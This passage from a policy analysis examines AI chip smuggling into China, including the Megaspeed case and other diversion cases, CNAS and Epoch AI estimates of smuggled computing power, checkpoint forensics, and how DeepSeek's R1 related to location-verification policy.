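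### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that began as part of a Chinese gaming business, is the most prominent and least settled case. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia tried to locate the hardware, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later told Bloomberg that it had found the rest in separate warehouses, but would not say how many servers it had seen there or when Megaspeed would install them.

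The US inquiry began in 2024. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has testified that Nvidia stopped shipments after it could not open certain boxes at a site in Malaysia, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. Over the following eight months, more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips still went to Megaspeed, according to shipping records examined in a New York Times investigation, which The Business Times carried as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*.

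Singapore police questioned Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, in June 2025 and took her passport. They returned it in February 2026 because the authorities lacked the evidence to charge her. By then BIS had paused its own investigation and handed the matter to the Justice Department. Bloomberg traced this decision to a call from Nvidia's general counsel. A Commerce Department spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

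The case drew wide attention only in autumn 2026, after reports of a relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, who are not related. US officials suspect her of spying for China, an allegation Beijing calls groundless. On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List. BIS will probably refuse them licences for US exports, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

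BIS justified the listing by citing a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, as Eastland and Diaz reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. BIS can show such a risk without proving that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the administration has presented no evidence that the company's chips went to China, according to Mint's *Nvidia share price slips 3%*. Huang told senators on 3 December that Nvidia had found no proof either but was still investigating, as The Korea Times reported in *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, and their investigation could end without charges, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip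 smuggling*.

| Case | Alleged quantity | Latest reported legal stage |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, early 2025 | About 15,600 H100s, if Epoch AI's two entries belong to it | Three men charged with fraud |
| ALX Solutions, 2025 | About 1,600 H100s | Two people charged |
| Florida, late 2025 | 400 A100s, plus two shipments that authorities stopped | Prosecutors' allegations |
| Hao Global, late 2025 | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal |
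| Supermicro servers, March 2026 | $2.5 billion sold to an intermediary, $510 million explicitly placed in China | Three people charged; Liaw pleaded not guilty |
| Thai front companies, March 2026 | None; both orders failed | Three arrests; decision on formal charges due by June 2026 |
| Taiwan, August 2026 | 74 servers smuggled, 56 seized | Nine people charged |
| Megaspeed, November 2026 | About 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not at first locate | Entity List; criminal investigation without charges |

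### What C4ADS could document

Researchers can use trade and procurement records to find chips without waiting for a prosecution. *Covert Compute* (C4ADS, September 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to describe three routes into China.

Some Chinese universities and research institutes bought restricted chips. C4ADS found at least 56 of them, worth $1.7 million and enough to fill seven eight-chip servers, in contracts dated between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026 (*AI Chips Fact Sheet*, 2026). The chips were part of much larger contracts, which went through small companies without credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

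Traders also moved chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. C4ADS counted 50 such shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. One Hong Kong importer accounted for $8.7 million in one day in March 2025, shortly before the rules tightened, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

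The last route is opaque ownership, and the example is Megaspeed, which had $4.6 billion of imports. Tom's Hardware treated the whole sum as hardware that had gone to China. C4ADS claimed only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. It could document $15.1 million on the other two routes combined, about a third of one per cent of Megaspeed's imports.

C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because the procurement records cover only about six months and it counted only chips explicitly named in the documents. A careful smuggler would leave the model number off the invoice. The records are therefore good evidence that these routes exist, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how many chips pass along them.

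### How officials lose sight of a chip

In most of these cases, the chips first went to a buyer in a country where the sale looked lawful. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country, which relabels the chips, sends them on to China and then disappears. If the first buyer lied about the end-user, the original export may have been illegal, but the seller and BIS would have seen nothing wrong with the paperwork. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell servers to cloud companies and data centres, and Huang said the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer".

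BIS has few people to enforce export controls. The Trump administration asked for 1,077 positions and $450 million for fiscal 2027, which Gerut reports would double the workforce devoted to export controls. That implies a current staff of about 540, many of whom presumably process licences or write rules. Congress had already approved an extra $44 million, and there are plans for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. Nvidia's own trade compliance team has about three dozen people, out of 42,000 employees.

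Counting Megaspeed's 136,000 chips by hand would take one BIS inspector about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks, excluding travel. This assumes that the chips are all in eight-chip servers, 17,000 in total, and that each server takes five minutes to check. Chips could also be moved between visits, and the inspector would need the owner's cooperation and the ability to recognise dummy servers.

BIS has other ways to find diverted chips. It can ask sellers for their records, compare an order with the space in the buyer's data centre, and follow the payments. The ALX and Taiwan cases both involved money from China, and the $170 million order of 2023 failed because a company checked its customer. But these methods depend on someone noticing a suspicious buyer, and the investigation that follows can take years.

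This explains the appeal of checking chips after export. Moving a label onto a dummy server might satisfy a visitor, but the dummy could not sign a reply with the missing chip's private key. If BIS used the replies to choose which data centres to inspect, as Brass and Aarne proposed, it would not have to wait for a bank transfer or text message to reveal a scheme.

A location check would have been less decisive in the Megaspeed case. Chips switched off in a warehouse cannot respond to the check, and neither can chips that someone in China has taken off the network. The check could have shown that 50,000 chips were not responding, but Nvidia had already found them missing. To learn more, BIS would have needed a deadline for installing the chips or the right to open the boxes.

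Better information would also not have made the government act on it. BIS had been looking at Megaspeed for about two years before the listing, and it added no one to the Entity List between October 2025 and that day. More staff or location data would not have helped while the investigation was on hold. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, told Transformer that location verification makes sense only if the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips.

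### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia's account of smuggling changed as the cases accumulated. In 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of diversion and argued that AI servers were too large and heavy to smuggle. Taiwanese prosecutors later described a group that had used forklifts and shipping containers. Mint reported that in October 2026 an Nvidia spokesperson said authorities and the media had identified only "insignificant diversion". In December Huang conceded to the Senate that smuggling had occurred.

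The October reply covers only diversion that someone has found and made public. A 2025 count would have missed the Supermicro servers, which allegedly went to China that spring but did not appear in an indictment until March 2026. Attorney General Todd Blanche has since spoken of dozens, if not hundreds, of export investigations, according to Minval Politika's *Генпрокурор США вступился за Nvidia на фоне расследований*.

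Whether the amount is insignificant also depends on what it is compared with. The known cases may be a small part of Nvidia's worldwide sales, which is the comparison that matters to its shareholders. For export controls, the relevant comparison is with China's other supplies. Epoch AI estimates that all the missing and allegedly diverted chips up to the end of 2025 had the combined computing power of nearly 300,000 H100s, about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. Much of the 300,000 comes from the Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations, which no court has tested.

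### Which cases came before the proposals

None of these cases became public early enough to explain the first proposals that prioritized export controls. Even Brass and Aarne's proposal of May 2024 came two months before the Wall Street Journal's investigation. The order for Thailand had already failed by then, but it did not appear in court records until 2026. The writers were responding to a risk they expected to grow, and later cases largely proved them right.

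The press investigations of 2024 and the Singapore charges could have influenced the work of 2025. They preceded the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks, which its sponsors introduced in May 2025. They also gave researchers cases to count, and in June CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases to estimate how many chips smugglers had taken to China in 2024. The Financial Times investigation came a month after that estimate, and the Supermicro arrests came ten months after the bill. Both were too late to have put location verification on the agenda, though they may have helped to keep it there.

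## Estimates of how many chips were smuggled

Nobody has counted the chips smuggled into China, so every total is an estimate based on the visible part of the trade. Analysts can add up the chips in schemes that prosecutors and reporters have found, then guess what share of all smuggling those schemes represent. They can also count the sellers in China, who advertise openly, and multiply that number by a typical seller's annual sales. Customs records offer a rough check, since one country's exports should appear in another country's import figures.

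### CNAS's estimate for 2024

Later estimates build on CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), for which Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist modelled the trade in 2024. They used reports from six news outlets and searched three Chinese online marketplaces, where they found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards. This implied that around 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024, though Grunewald and Fist called the data patchy and probably unreliable. For example, two resellers could advertise the same servers before either had bought them.

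Grunewald and Fist modeled two routes for smuggling chips into China. In one, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large volumes directly from server builders or chip makers, and send on part of what they receive. The model uses a range instead of a single value for each uncertain input, such as the number of fronts or the size of an order. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly picked a random value from every range and calculated a total. The median total was about 140,000 chips, and the plausible results ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

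Epoch AI later reused some of CNAS's inputs for the market inside China, which show why the range is so wide. Epoch AI assumed that there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips, which gives a total of 117,000 chips. Varying only the number of sellers gives totals from 59,000 to 235,000, while varying only the number of chips per seller gives totals from 15,000 to 900,000. Nearly all the uncertainty is therefore in how much each seller sells, and the main evidence for that is what sellers told reporters about their own business.

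CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. For inference, or running trained models, the median was 6%. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with the rules of the time, was still a legal alternative that year.

### Epoch AI's estimate to the end of 2025

In April 2026 Epoch AI extended the calculation to the end of 2025 and switched the unit to H100-equivalents. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a chip's value in this unit is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. Epoch AI's median estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents, and it was 90% confident that the true figure lay between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. At the upper end of the range, smuggled chips would have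 supplied most of China's AI computing power.

One half of the model starts from twelve alleged cases of diversion, which together come to about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for roughly nine-tenths of that computing power. A simplified version of the calculation, using middle values, goes like this:

- The Supermicro allegation covers 141,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the servers went to China, so the middle value is 106,000.
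- Megaspeed's missing chips come to 111,000. Anything from none to all of them may have gone to China, which gives a middle value of 55,500.
- The other ten cases add 30,000, for a total of about 191,000.
- Epoch AI expects reports to be about 80% accurate overall, which reduces the total to 153,000.
- It assumes that investigators and journalists have detected a quarter of all diversion. Dividing by 0.25 gives 612,000.

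The full simulation produced a somewhat lower median for this half, 530,000, but the short version is close enough to show which assumption matters most. Each row below changes one input and leaves the others at their middle values.

| Assumption | Range | Resulting total, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of diversion detected | 80% to 10% | 191,000 to 1.53 million |
| Megaspeed's missing chips that went to China | None to all | 434,000 to 790,000 |
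| Supermicro servers that went to China | Half to all | 499,000 to 725,000 |
| Overall accuracy of the reports | 61% to 94% | 467,000 to 719,000 |

The estimated total depends far more on the detection rate than on anything a court could establish about the two big cases, and nobody has measured that rate for chips. Epoch AI was influenced by detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expected chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments. The main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%, which would raise the lowest total in the table to 255,000.

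A detection rate of 25% means that three chips were smuggled undetected for every one detected. In the simplified calculation, that is another 459,000 H100-equivalents, or more than three times the size of Supermicro's alleged scheme. Some undiscovered schemes of that size could exist, since BIS had put a hold on shipments to Supermicro's customer long before the case became public. The hidden trade could also consist of many small deals. But large schemes are probably easier to detect than small ones. If so, the known cases cover a larger share of the smuggled computing power than a rate taken from tax evasion suggests, and the estimate is too high.

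The other half of Epoch AI's model multiplies the number of sellers by sales per seller, as CNAS did. For 2025, it widens the range for the number of sellers to between 20 and 200. It also allows for much larger sellers between April and July, when the US had stopped sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that a single firm sold nearly $400 million of chips in that period. The model also adjusts for buyers who arranged their own imports. This half gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

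Epoch AI then averaged the two halves, giving more weight to the diversion cases. This narrowed the range and raised its low end from 180,000 in the diversion half to 290,000 in the combined estimate. The narrower range is a real gain in precision only if the two halves are wrong for different reasons. Five cases appear in both, and both halves depend heavily on the same few newspaper investigations, so 180,000 may be the safer lower limit. Epoch AI also considers it almost certain that the total exceeds 300,000, which is hard to reconcile with either range.

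### Why the totals seem to disagree

Chip counts don't reflect differences in computing power between old and new models. In Epoch AI's list of cases, 400 A100s equal 126 H100-equivalents, or about 0.3 each, while one B200 equals roughly 2.5. A hundred thousand smuggled chips could therefore equal about 32,000 H100-equivalents if they were all A100s, or 250,000 if they were all B200s. To convert between chip counts and H100-equivalents, an analyst also has to guess which models were smuggled and in what proportions.

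CNAS's 140,000 and Epoch AI's 660,000 look almost five times apart, but they cover different periods and use different units. Epoch AI compared its medians with CNAS's and with those of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, who projected CNAS's figure forward to 2025:

| | CNAS, 2024 | Zakaria, 2025 | Epoch AI, 2024 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 136,000 | 216,000 | 169,000 | 280,000 |
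| H100-equivalents | 103,000 | 312,000 | 159,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024 is about a quarter higher than CNAS's. Measured in H100-equivalents, it is more than half higher, because Epoch AI assumed that a smaller share of the chips were old A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half the chips were Blackwells, so the average smuggled chip counted as 1.7 H100s.

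The three estimates of chip counts are not independent, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were. Zakaria started from CNAS's estimate. Epoch AI modelled its market calculation on CNAS's and thanks Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria for their comments. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, all three estimates are probably off in the same direction.

Other writers also drop the units when they repeat these figures. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate of "over 450,000" chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 without naming its source. The most likely source is Epoch AI, whose median for the two years combined is 466,000 chips. (This is more than the sum of the two yearly medians because medians of skewed distributions cannot simply be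 added.) Zakaria's cumulative total of 452,000 is closer, but it is in H100-equivalents. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, credits Epoch AI with an estimate of about two million chips. That is above Epoch AI's published range in either unit, so it is best not to rely on it unless another source is found.

### A gap in the customs records

In September 2026 Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records, a method that does not depend on sellers or prosecutors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers have good reason to hide the destination from Malaysian officials but much less reason to hide the origin from Chinese officials, since China does not forbid the trade.

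The missing $3.2 billion would buy about 100,000 chips at the roughly $31,000 per chip implied by the Supermicro allegation. That quantity, for one route, is well within Epoch AI's total for all routes. But servers do not always contain AI chips, and customs records can differ without any smuggling. If a Malaysian-made server passes through Singapore, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore while China records an import from Malaysia. Epoch AI claims only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling.

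### Servers that Lava found online

Another kind of evidence is technical traces from the chips or from what they produced. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava reported 32 B300 chips at internet addresses that geolocate to China. Operators had left Nvidia's DCGM Exporter, a server monitoring tool, open to the internet without a password, so anyone who connected could read each chip's exact model and unique identifier (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

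The 32 B300s would fill four eight-chip servers. They were among 4,724 Nvidia processors that Lava found at Chinese addresses. Of these, 374 were from the Blackwell generation, which also includes gaming cards, so they may not all be data-centre chips. The press traced the B300s' addresses to the state-owned carrier China Telecom, which Lava did not name in its post.

Lava cautioned that an internet address does not prove where a machine is, because a proxy or private network can route traffic through China while the hardware is elsewhere. It also said the discovery does not establish that anyone violated export controls. Nvidia did not deny the finding but put diversion in recent court cases at under half of one per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

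The scan cannot be used to estimate the total number of smuggled chips either, because it found only misconfigured servers and would miss a smuggler who had closed the port. Lava's sample covered about 2,000 servers worldwide, and Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* reports that nearly half of the roughly 300 organisations were in the United States. The scan is more useful for finding leads, because Nvidia might identify the first buyer if it can match the identifiers to its sales records.

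Paper records can sometimes locate a chip more reliably than a network scan. In November Bloomberg found a serial number in loan documents from a Shanghai company that had offered a server rack as collateral. The number matched a GB300 rack, which holds 72 Blackwell chips, in a public warranty database, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The rack was in a Shanghai data centre, according to the documents, but it is unclear how it got there.

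### What model files reveal about chips

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published a method in November 2026 he calls "checkpoint forensics". A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. The method works on models whose developers have released the weights, as many Chinese companies do.

Before training starts, software fills the weights with starting values that look random but follow from a single number, the seed. The chip divides this work among its processing units, and the number of units determines where each value goes. In DePue's simplified example, cited in Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, one of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 workers the same values go to positions 1, 41 and 81. Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, have 132 processing units, the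 B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152.

Training changes most of the starting values but can leave a few intact, such as those for symbols that never occur in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for any that reproduced the surviving values, then tested the matches on weights he had kept out of the search. Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell layouts, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper layouts.

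DePue also ran the process on real chips. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights exactly, and an H100 reproduced none. The result was reversed for the older DeepSeek-V3, where an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and a B300 failed, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026) reports that he then applied the method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the results matched every time. This is good evidence that the method can identify a chip's generation, though it cannot distinguish chips within a generation that share a layout, such as the H100 and H200.

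The one known alternative explanation is that the developers used AMD's MI300X, which the US also restricts and which can produce the same layouts if someone switches off half or more of its processing units. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DePue could distinguish the two makers' chips by small differences in their arithmetic. Of the 377 values on which the chips disagree, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He could not run this test for the other five models, but he thinks it very unlikely that a developer would have set up a whole cluster with so many units switched off.

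The match identifies the chips that set the starting values, but a developer could have moved the model to other hardware before training it. The match does not show who owned the chips, and by the report's own account its findings "do not establish where the chips were located", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). A Chinese company could have smuggled the chips in or rented them in Malaysia, and renting was generally lawful until BIS changed its rules later that month. In July, the White House's science adviser had accused Moonshot of obtaining chips both ways, by acquiring GB300 servers and by using others in Thailand.

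DePue estimates that the five largest training runs used about 12,000 Blackwells, although he has little confidence in such figures. That is around 30,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the low end of Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million for smuggled chips. Even if every chip used in those runs had been smuggled, the total could still be at either end of that range. Figures for training runs therefore cannot confirm or refute the smuggling estimates, which exclude rented chips.

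Independent checks were limited in the days after publication. DePue said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had verified the results, but he did not name them. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reported that DePue's public code came with data for only five checkpoints and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. The method found no Blackwell trace in the latest models it examined from Alibaba, Tencent and several others, which still matched Hopper, and this suggests that it does not simply find Blackwells everywhere.

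### What the estimates added, and when

The cases alone could not show whether smuggling was a minor problem or a main source of China's computing power. The estimates make it credible that smuggling was a main source, but they do not settle the question, because most of the increase from 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents to 660,000 comes from the assumed detection rate. CNAS recommended software-based location verification partly because it would produce data on the scale of smuggling. If owners had to show regularly that their chips were outside China, BIS could count the chips that did not respond and would depend less on a detection rate taken from tax fraud.

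None of these totals existed when CNAS, RAND and IAPS put export controls first in early 2024. Gregory Allen says in written testimony to the House science committee that industry sources told him large smuggling operations were under way by then. The three organizations may have heard similar things, but they had no published number to cite.

CNAS's estimate came much closer to Congress's turn toward export-control enforcement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, a month before CNAS published. Ten days later, AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) previewed the CNAS estimate as 100,000 chips, with a range from tens of thousands to one million. The bill's drafters could have seen a similar draft, but nothing public shows that they did. Epoch AI dates Zakaria's projection to April 2025, which is probably a mistake, since the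 projection builds on the CNAS figure published that June. Epoch AI published its own estimate a year after the bill was introduced. By the time Lava and DePue published their findings, location verification had been before Congress for about seventeen months.

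## The DeepSeek shock as a before-and-after test

If a single event turned Washington's attention to smuggled chips, it was probably the release of DeepSeek's R1 on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem step by step before answering. It performed about as well as o1, a model OpenAI had announced only the previous September. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general model it had released in December 2024. The exact release date allows a simple test, because nothing officials and researchers did before then can have been a response to R1.

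A week later, Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in one day, a record, according to TechSpot. DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, and investors wondered whether anyone would still need so many expensive chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, objected that this figure covered only chip time for the main training run and left out research, staff and the purchase of the chips. They estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, and noted that demand was already affecting H100 prices.

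### Opposite conclusions about export controls

People could read R1 as proof either that export controls don't work or that chips were getting past them. If DeepSeek had nearly caught up with OpenAI using a small number of inferior chips, then keeping the best chips out of China had not held it back, and its engineers might even have learned to use chips better because they had so few. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, made a similar argument to a House subcommittee in April 2025. She saw no benefit in a technological cold war because "people figure out a way to do things differently, cheaper, and better" (quoted in Huot-Marchand, 2025, *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*). But if DeepSeek had tens of thousands of chips that it should never have received, the problem was enforcement.

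Another possibility is that DeepSeek bought good chips lawfully because the rules had let Nvidia sell them. In that case the rules were too loose, and even perfect enforcement would not have stopped the sales.

These explanations can each be partly true. CSIS argued in March 2025 that DeepSeek had made real technical breakthroughs, and that policymakers should not attribute its success to theft and propaganda. But the explanations lead to different policies, so it mattered a great deal which chips DeepSeek had and when it bought them.

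### DeepSeek's account of its chips

DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia made for China after the October 2022 export controls. As Allen explains, those controls applied to chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia reduced the connection speed and left the processing power unchanged, so for about a year Chinese companies could lawfully buy a chip that calculated as fast as an H100. The United States banned exports of the H800 to China in 2023, but DeepSeek and High-Flyer had already stockpiled it, according to the South China Morning Post.

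DeepSeek's account is at least consistent. It reported a training time of 3.7 days per trillion tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and a total of 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 55 days. Epoch AI calculated that the run would have taken about 2.66 million chip-hours and cost $5.3 million at $2 per chip-hour. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, started from the chips' rated speed instead and also found DeepSeek's total of 2.8 million chip-hours plausible. Both calculations rely on figures that DeepSeek supplied, so they cannot prove that it used H800s. DePue's match of V3 to Nvidia's Hopper chips cannot prove this either, because Hopper chips include both the H800 and the H100.

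None of this shows how many chips DeepSeek owned in total, since a company can train one model on 2,048 chips and own many more. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that it had trained R1 for 80 hours on 512 H800s. In a supplementary filing, it acknowledged for the first time that it also owned A100s, which it had used for early experiments, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*.

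### SemiAnalysis's larger number

Patel and colleagues were estimating something else, namely all the chips to which DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access. The two companies shared these chips and used them for trading and research as well as for training and running models. The estimate was around 50,000 Hopper chips, in addition to 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer had bought in 2021. Most of these were models that Nvidia could lawfully sell to China at some point:

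| Chip | Estimated number | Could Nvidia sell it to China? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Yes, when High-Flyer bought them in 2021 |
| H800 | About 10,000 | Yes, until the ban of 2023 |
| H20 | About 30,000, if they make up the rest of the Hoppers | Yes, until April 2025 |
| H100 | About 10,000 | No, the controls of October 2022 covered it |

The 10,000 H100s, about a sixth of the total, are therefore the only clear sign of a breach. DeepSeek could also have bought some of its H800s after the ban. But Patel and colleagues wrote that the chips were in several places, and an H100 that DeepSeek used abroad need not have been smuggled. They stated the purchase of 10,000 A100s as fact but introduced the figures for Hopper chips with "we believe".

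Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, claimed that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Stratechery guessed that he was thinking of a November 2024 post in which Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said DeepSeek had "over 50k Hopper GPUs". If so, Wang had described a mix of mostly lawful chips as if all of them were banned. Patel and colleagues corrected the claim in their January analysis without naming Wang.

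### The Select Committee's report

On 16 April 2025 the House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a bipartisan report on the company's ties to the Chinese state, its handling of user data and its chips. In its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the committee hedged its claims about the chips, writing that DeepSeek had "reportedly" used more than 60,000 of them and that they "may have been obtained" in circumvention of export controls.

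The committee's figure of 60,000 came from SemiAnalysis, according to Claims Journal (2025), so it does not independently confirm the earlier estimate. It also equals the 50,000 Hoppers plus the 10,000 A100s, which suggests that it included chips bought before any restrictions existed. According to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, the committee also cited a February Reuters report on the Singapore arrests as evidence of smuggling. However, the fraud charges in that case did not establish where the chips had gone.

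The House Select Committee on China soon dropped its qualifications. In the 25 April issue of its newsletter, *The Select* (2025), it wrote that Nvidia chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek through shell companies and other intermediaries. In later statements it referred more vaguely to chips "restricted from export to China". By then that phrase applied to an H800 even if DeepSeek had bought it lawfully, so a reader could easily mistake a legal purchase for smuggling.

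The committee's leaders, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, asked Nvidia about its customers in 11 Asian countries. Nvidia replied that the government tells American businesses what they can sell and where, and that the company follows these directions "to the letter". This reply covered Nvidia's own sales but did not address what a reseller in Singapore might have done with the chips afterwards.

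In January 2026 Moolenaar wrote to the Commerce Secretary about records of the technical help Nvidia had given DeepSeek. He acknowledged that when Nvidia provided the help, DeepSeek looked like an ordinary commercial customer, with no public sign that it was a military contractor (House Select Committee on China (2026)). According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, he said the help had let DeepSeek get high performance out of H800s. This fits DeepSeek's own account of the chips it trained on and is not evidence that it had smuggled H100s.

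### What was in place before R1

Most of the ideas for tracking chips were public before the dispute over DeepSeek's chips began. CNAS and RAND had prioritized export controls a year before DeepSeek released R1, and IAPS had published its location-verification proposal in May 2024. That proposal includes a section on delay-based methods for what Brass and Aarne call "The Anti-Smuggling Geolocation Problem", with a case study of Japan and China.

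BIS had also acted, which is more telling than researchers' proposals because those can go years without affecting the government. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* lists what data-centre operators must provide when they apply for approval as trusted buyers. In its January 2025 rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips, BIS added a requirement that some applicants describe how they can verify that their chips have not left the approved country, for example "from the ping times to nearby secure servers".

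The rule came only days before the shock. The Office of the Federal Register posted it for public inspection on 10 January, according to BIS (2025), ten days before R1's release and more than two weeks before Nvidia's shares fell. It took effect on 13 January and appeared in print on 15 January. The docket number, 250107-0007, appears to contain an even earlier date, 7 January.

R1 came out too late to have caused the rule, but DeepSeek's earlier work could have influenced it. V3 had come out in December, and SemiAnalysis had been writing about the company for months before the public noticed it. Still, the rule fills 41 pages of the Federal Register and affected most countries in the world, so BIS is unlikely to have drafted it and agreed it with other departments in the two weeks after V3. Burga, writing while the rule was new, thought BIS kept extending its controls partly because of mounting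 evidence of smuggling, and he did not mention DeepSeek.

His proposal also shows that the regulator was influencing the researchers by this point. In the draft rule text of his broader proposal, this outside researcher copied BIS's wording almost exactly, giving "from ping times to nearby secure servers" as an example of how to check a location. IAPS had developed the idea in 2024, and it was in a federal rule by early January 2025, shortly before his proposal.

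### The months after R1

The best evidence that DeepSeek had an effect comes from Congress. Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act 109 days after R1's release. A House version followed on 15 May, 29 days after the Select Committee's DeepSeek report, with Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi among its leading sponsors. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, the Select Committee described it as a response to the concerns in that report, according to Asianet Newsable.

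That statement is direct evidence of motive, but the committee made it ten months after the bill's introduction and had an interest in showing that its report had led to legislation. It also covers only some of the sponsors, since Cotton had already introduced his version in the Senate. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) attributes the House bill to reports of smuggled chips and does not mention DeepSeek. It quotes Bill Huizenga, who introduced the bill, on keeping people from circumventing export controls.

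However, smuggling reports and DeepSeek are hard to separate as explanations. The Singapore arrests probably received much of their attention because the chips might have gone to DeepSeek. A congressional aide who read about the case in February 2025 would have learned about a smuggling route and a successful Chinese model in the same article. A sponsor could then sincerely cite smuggling as the reason for the bill even though DeepSeek had made smuggling seem urgent.

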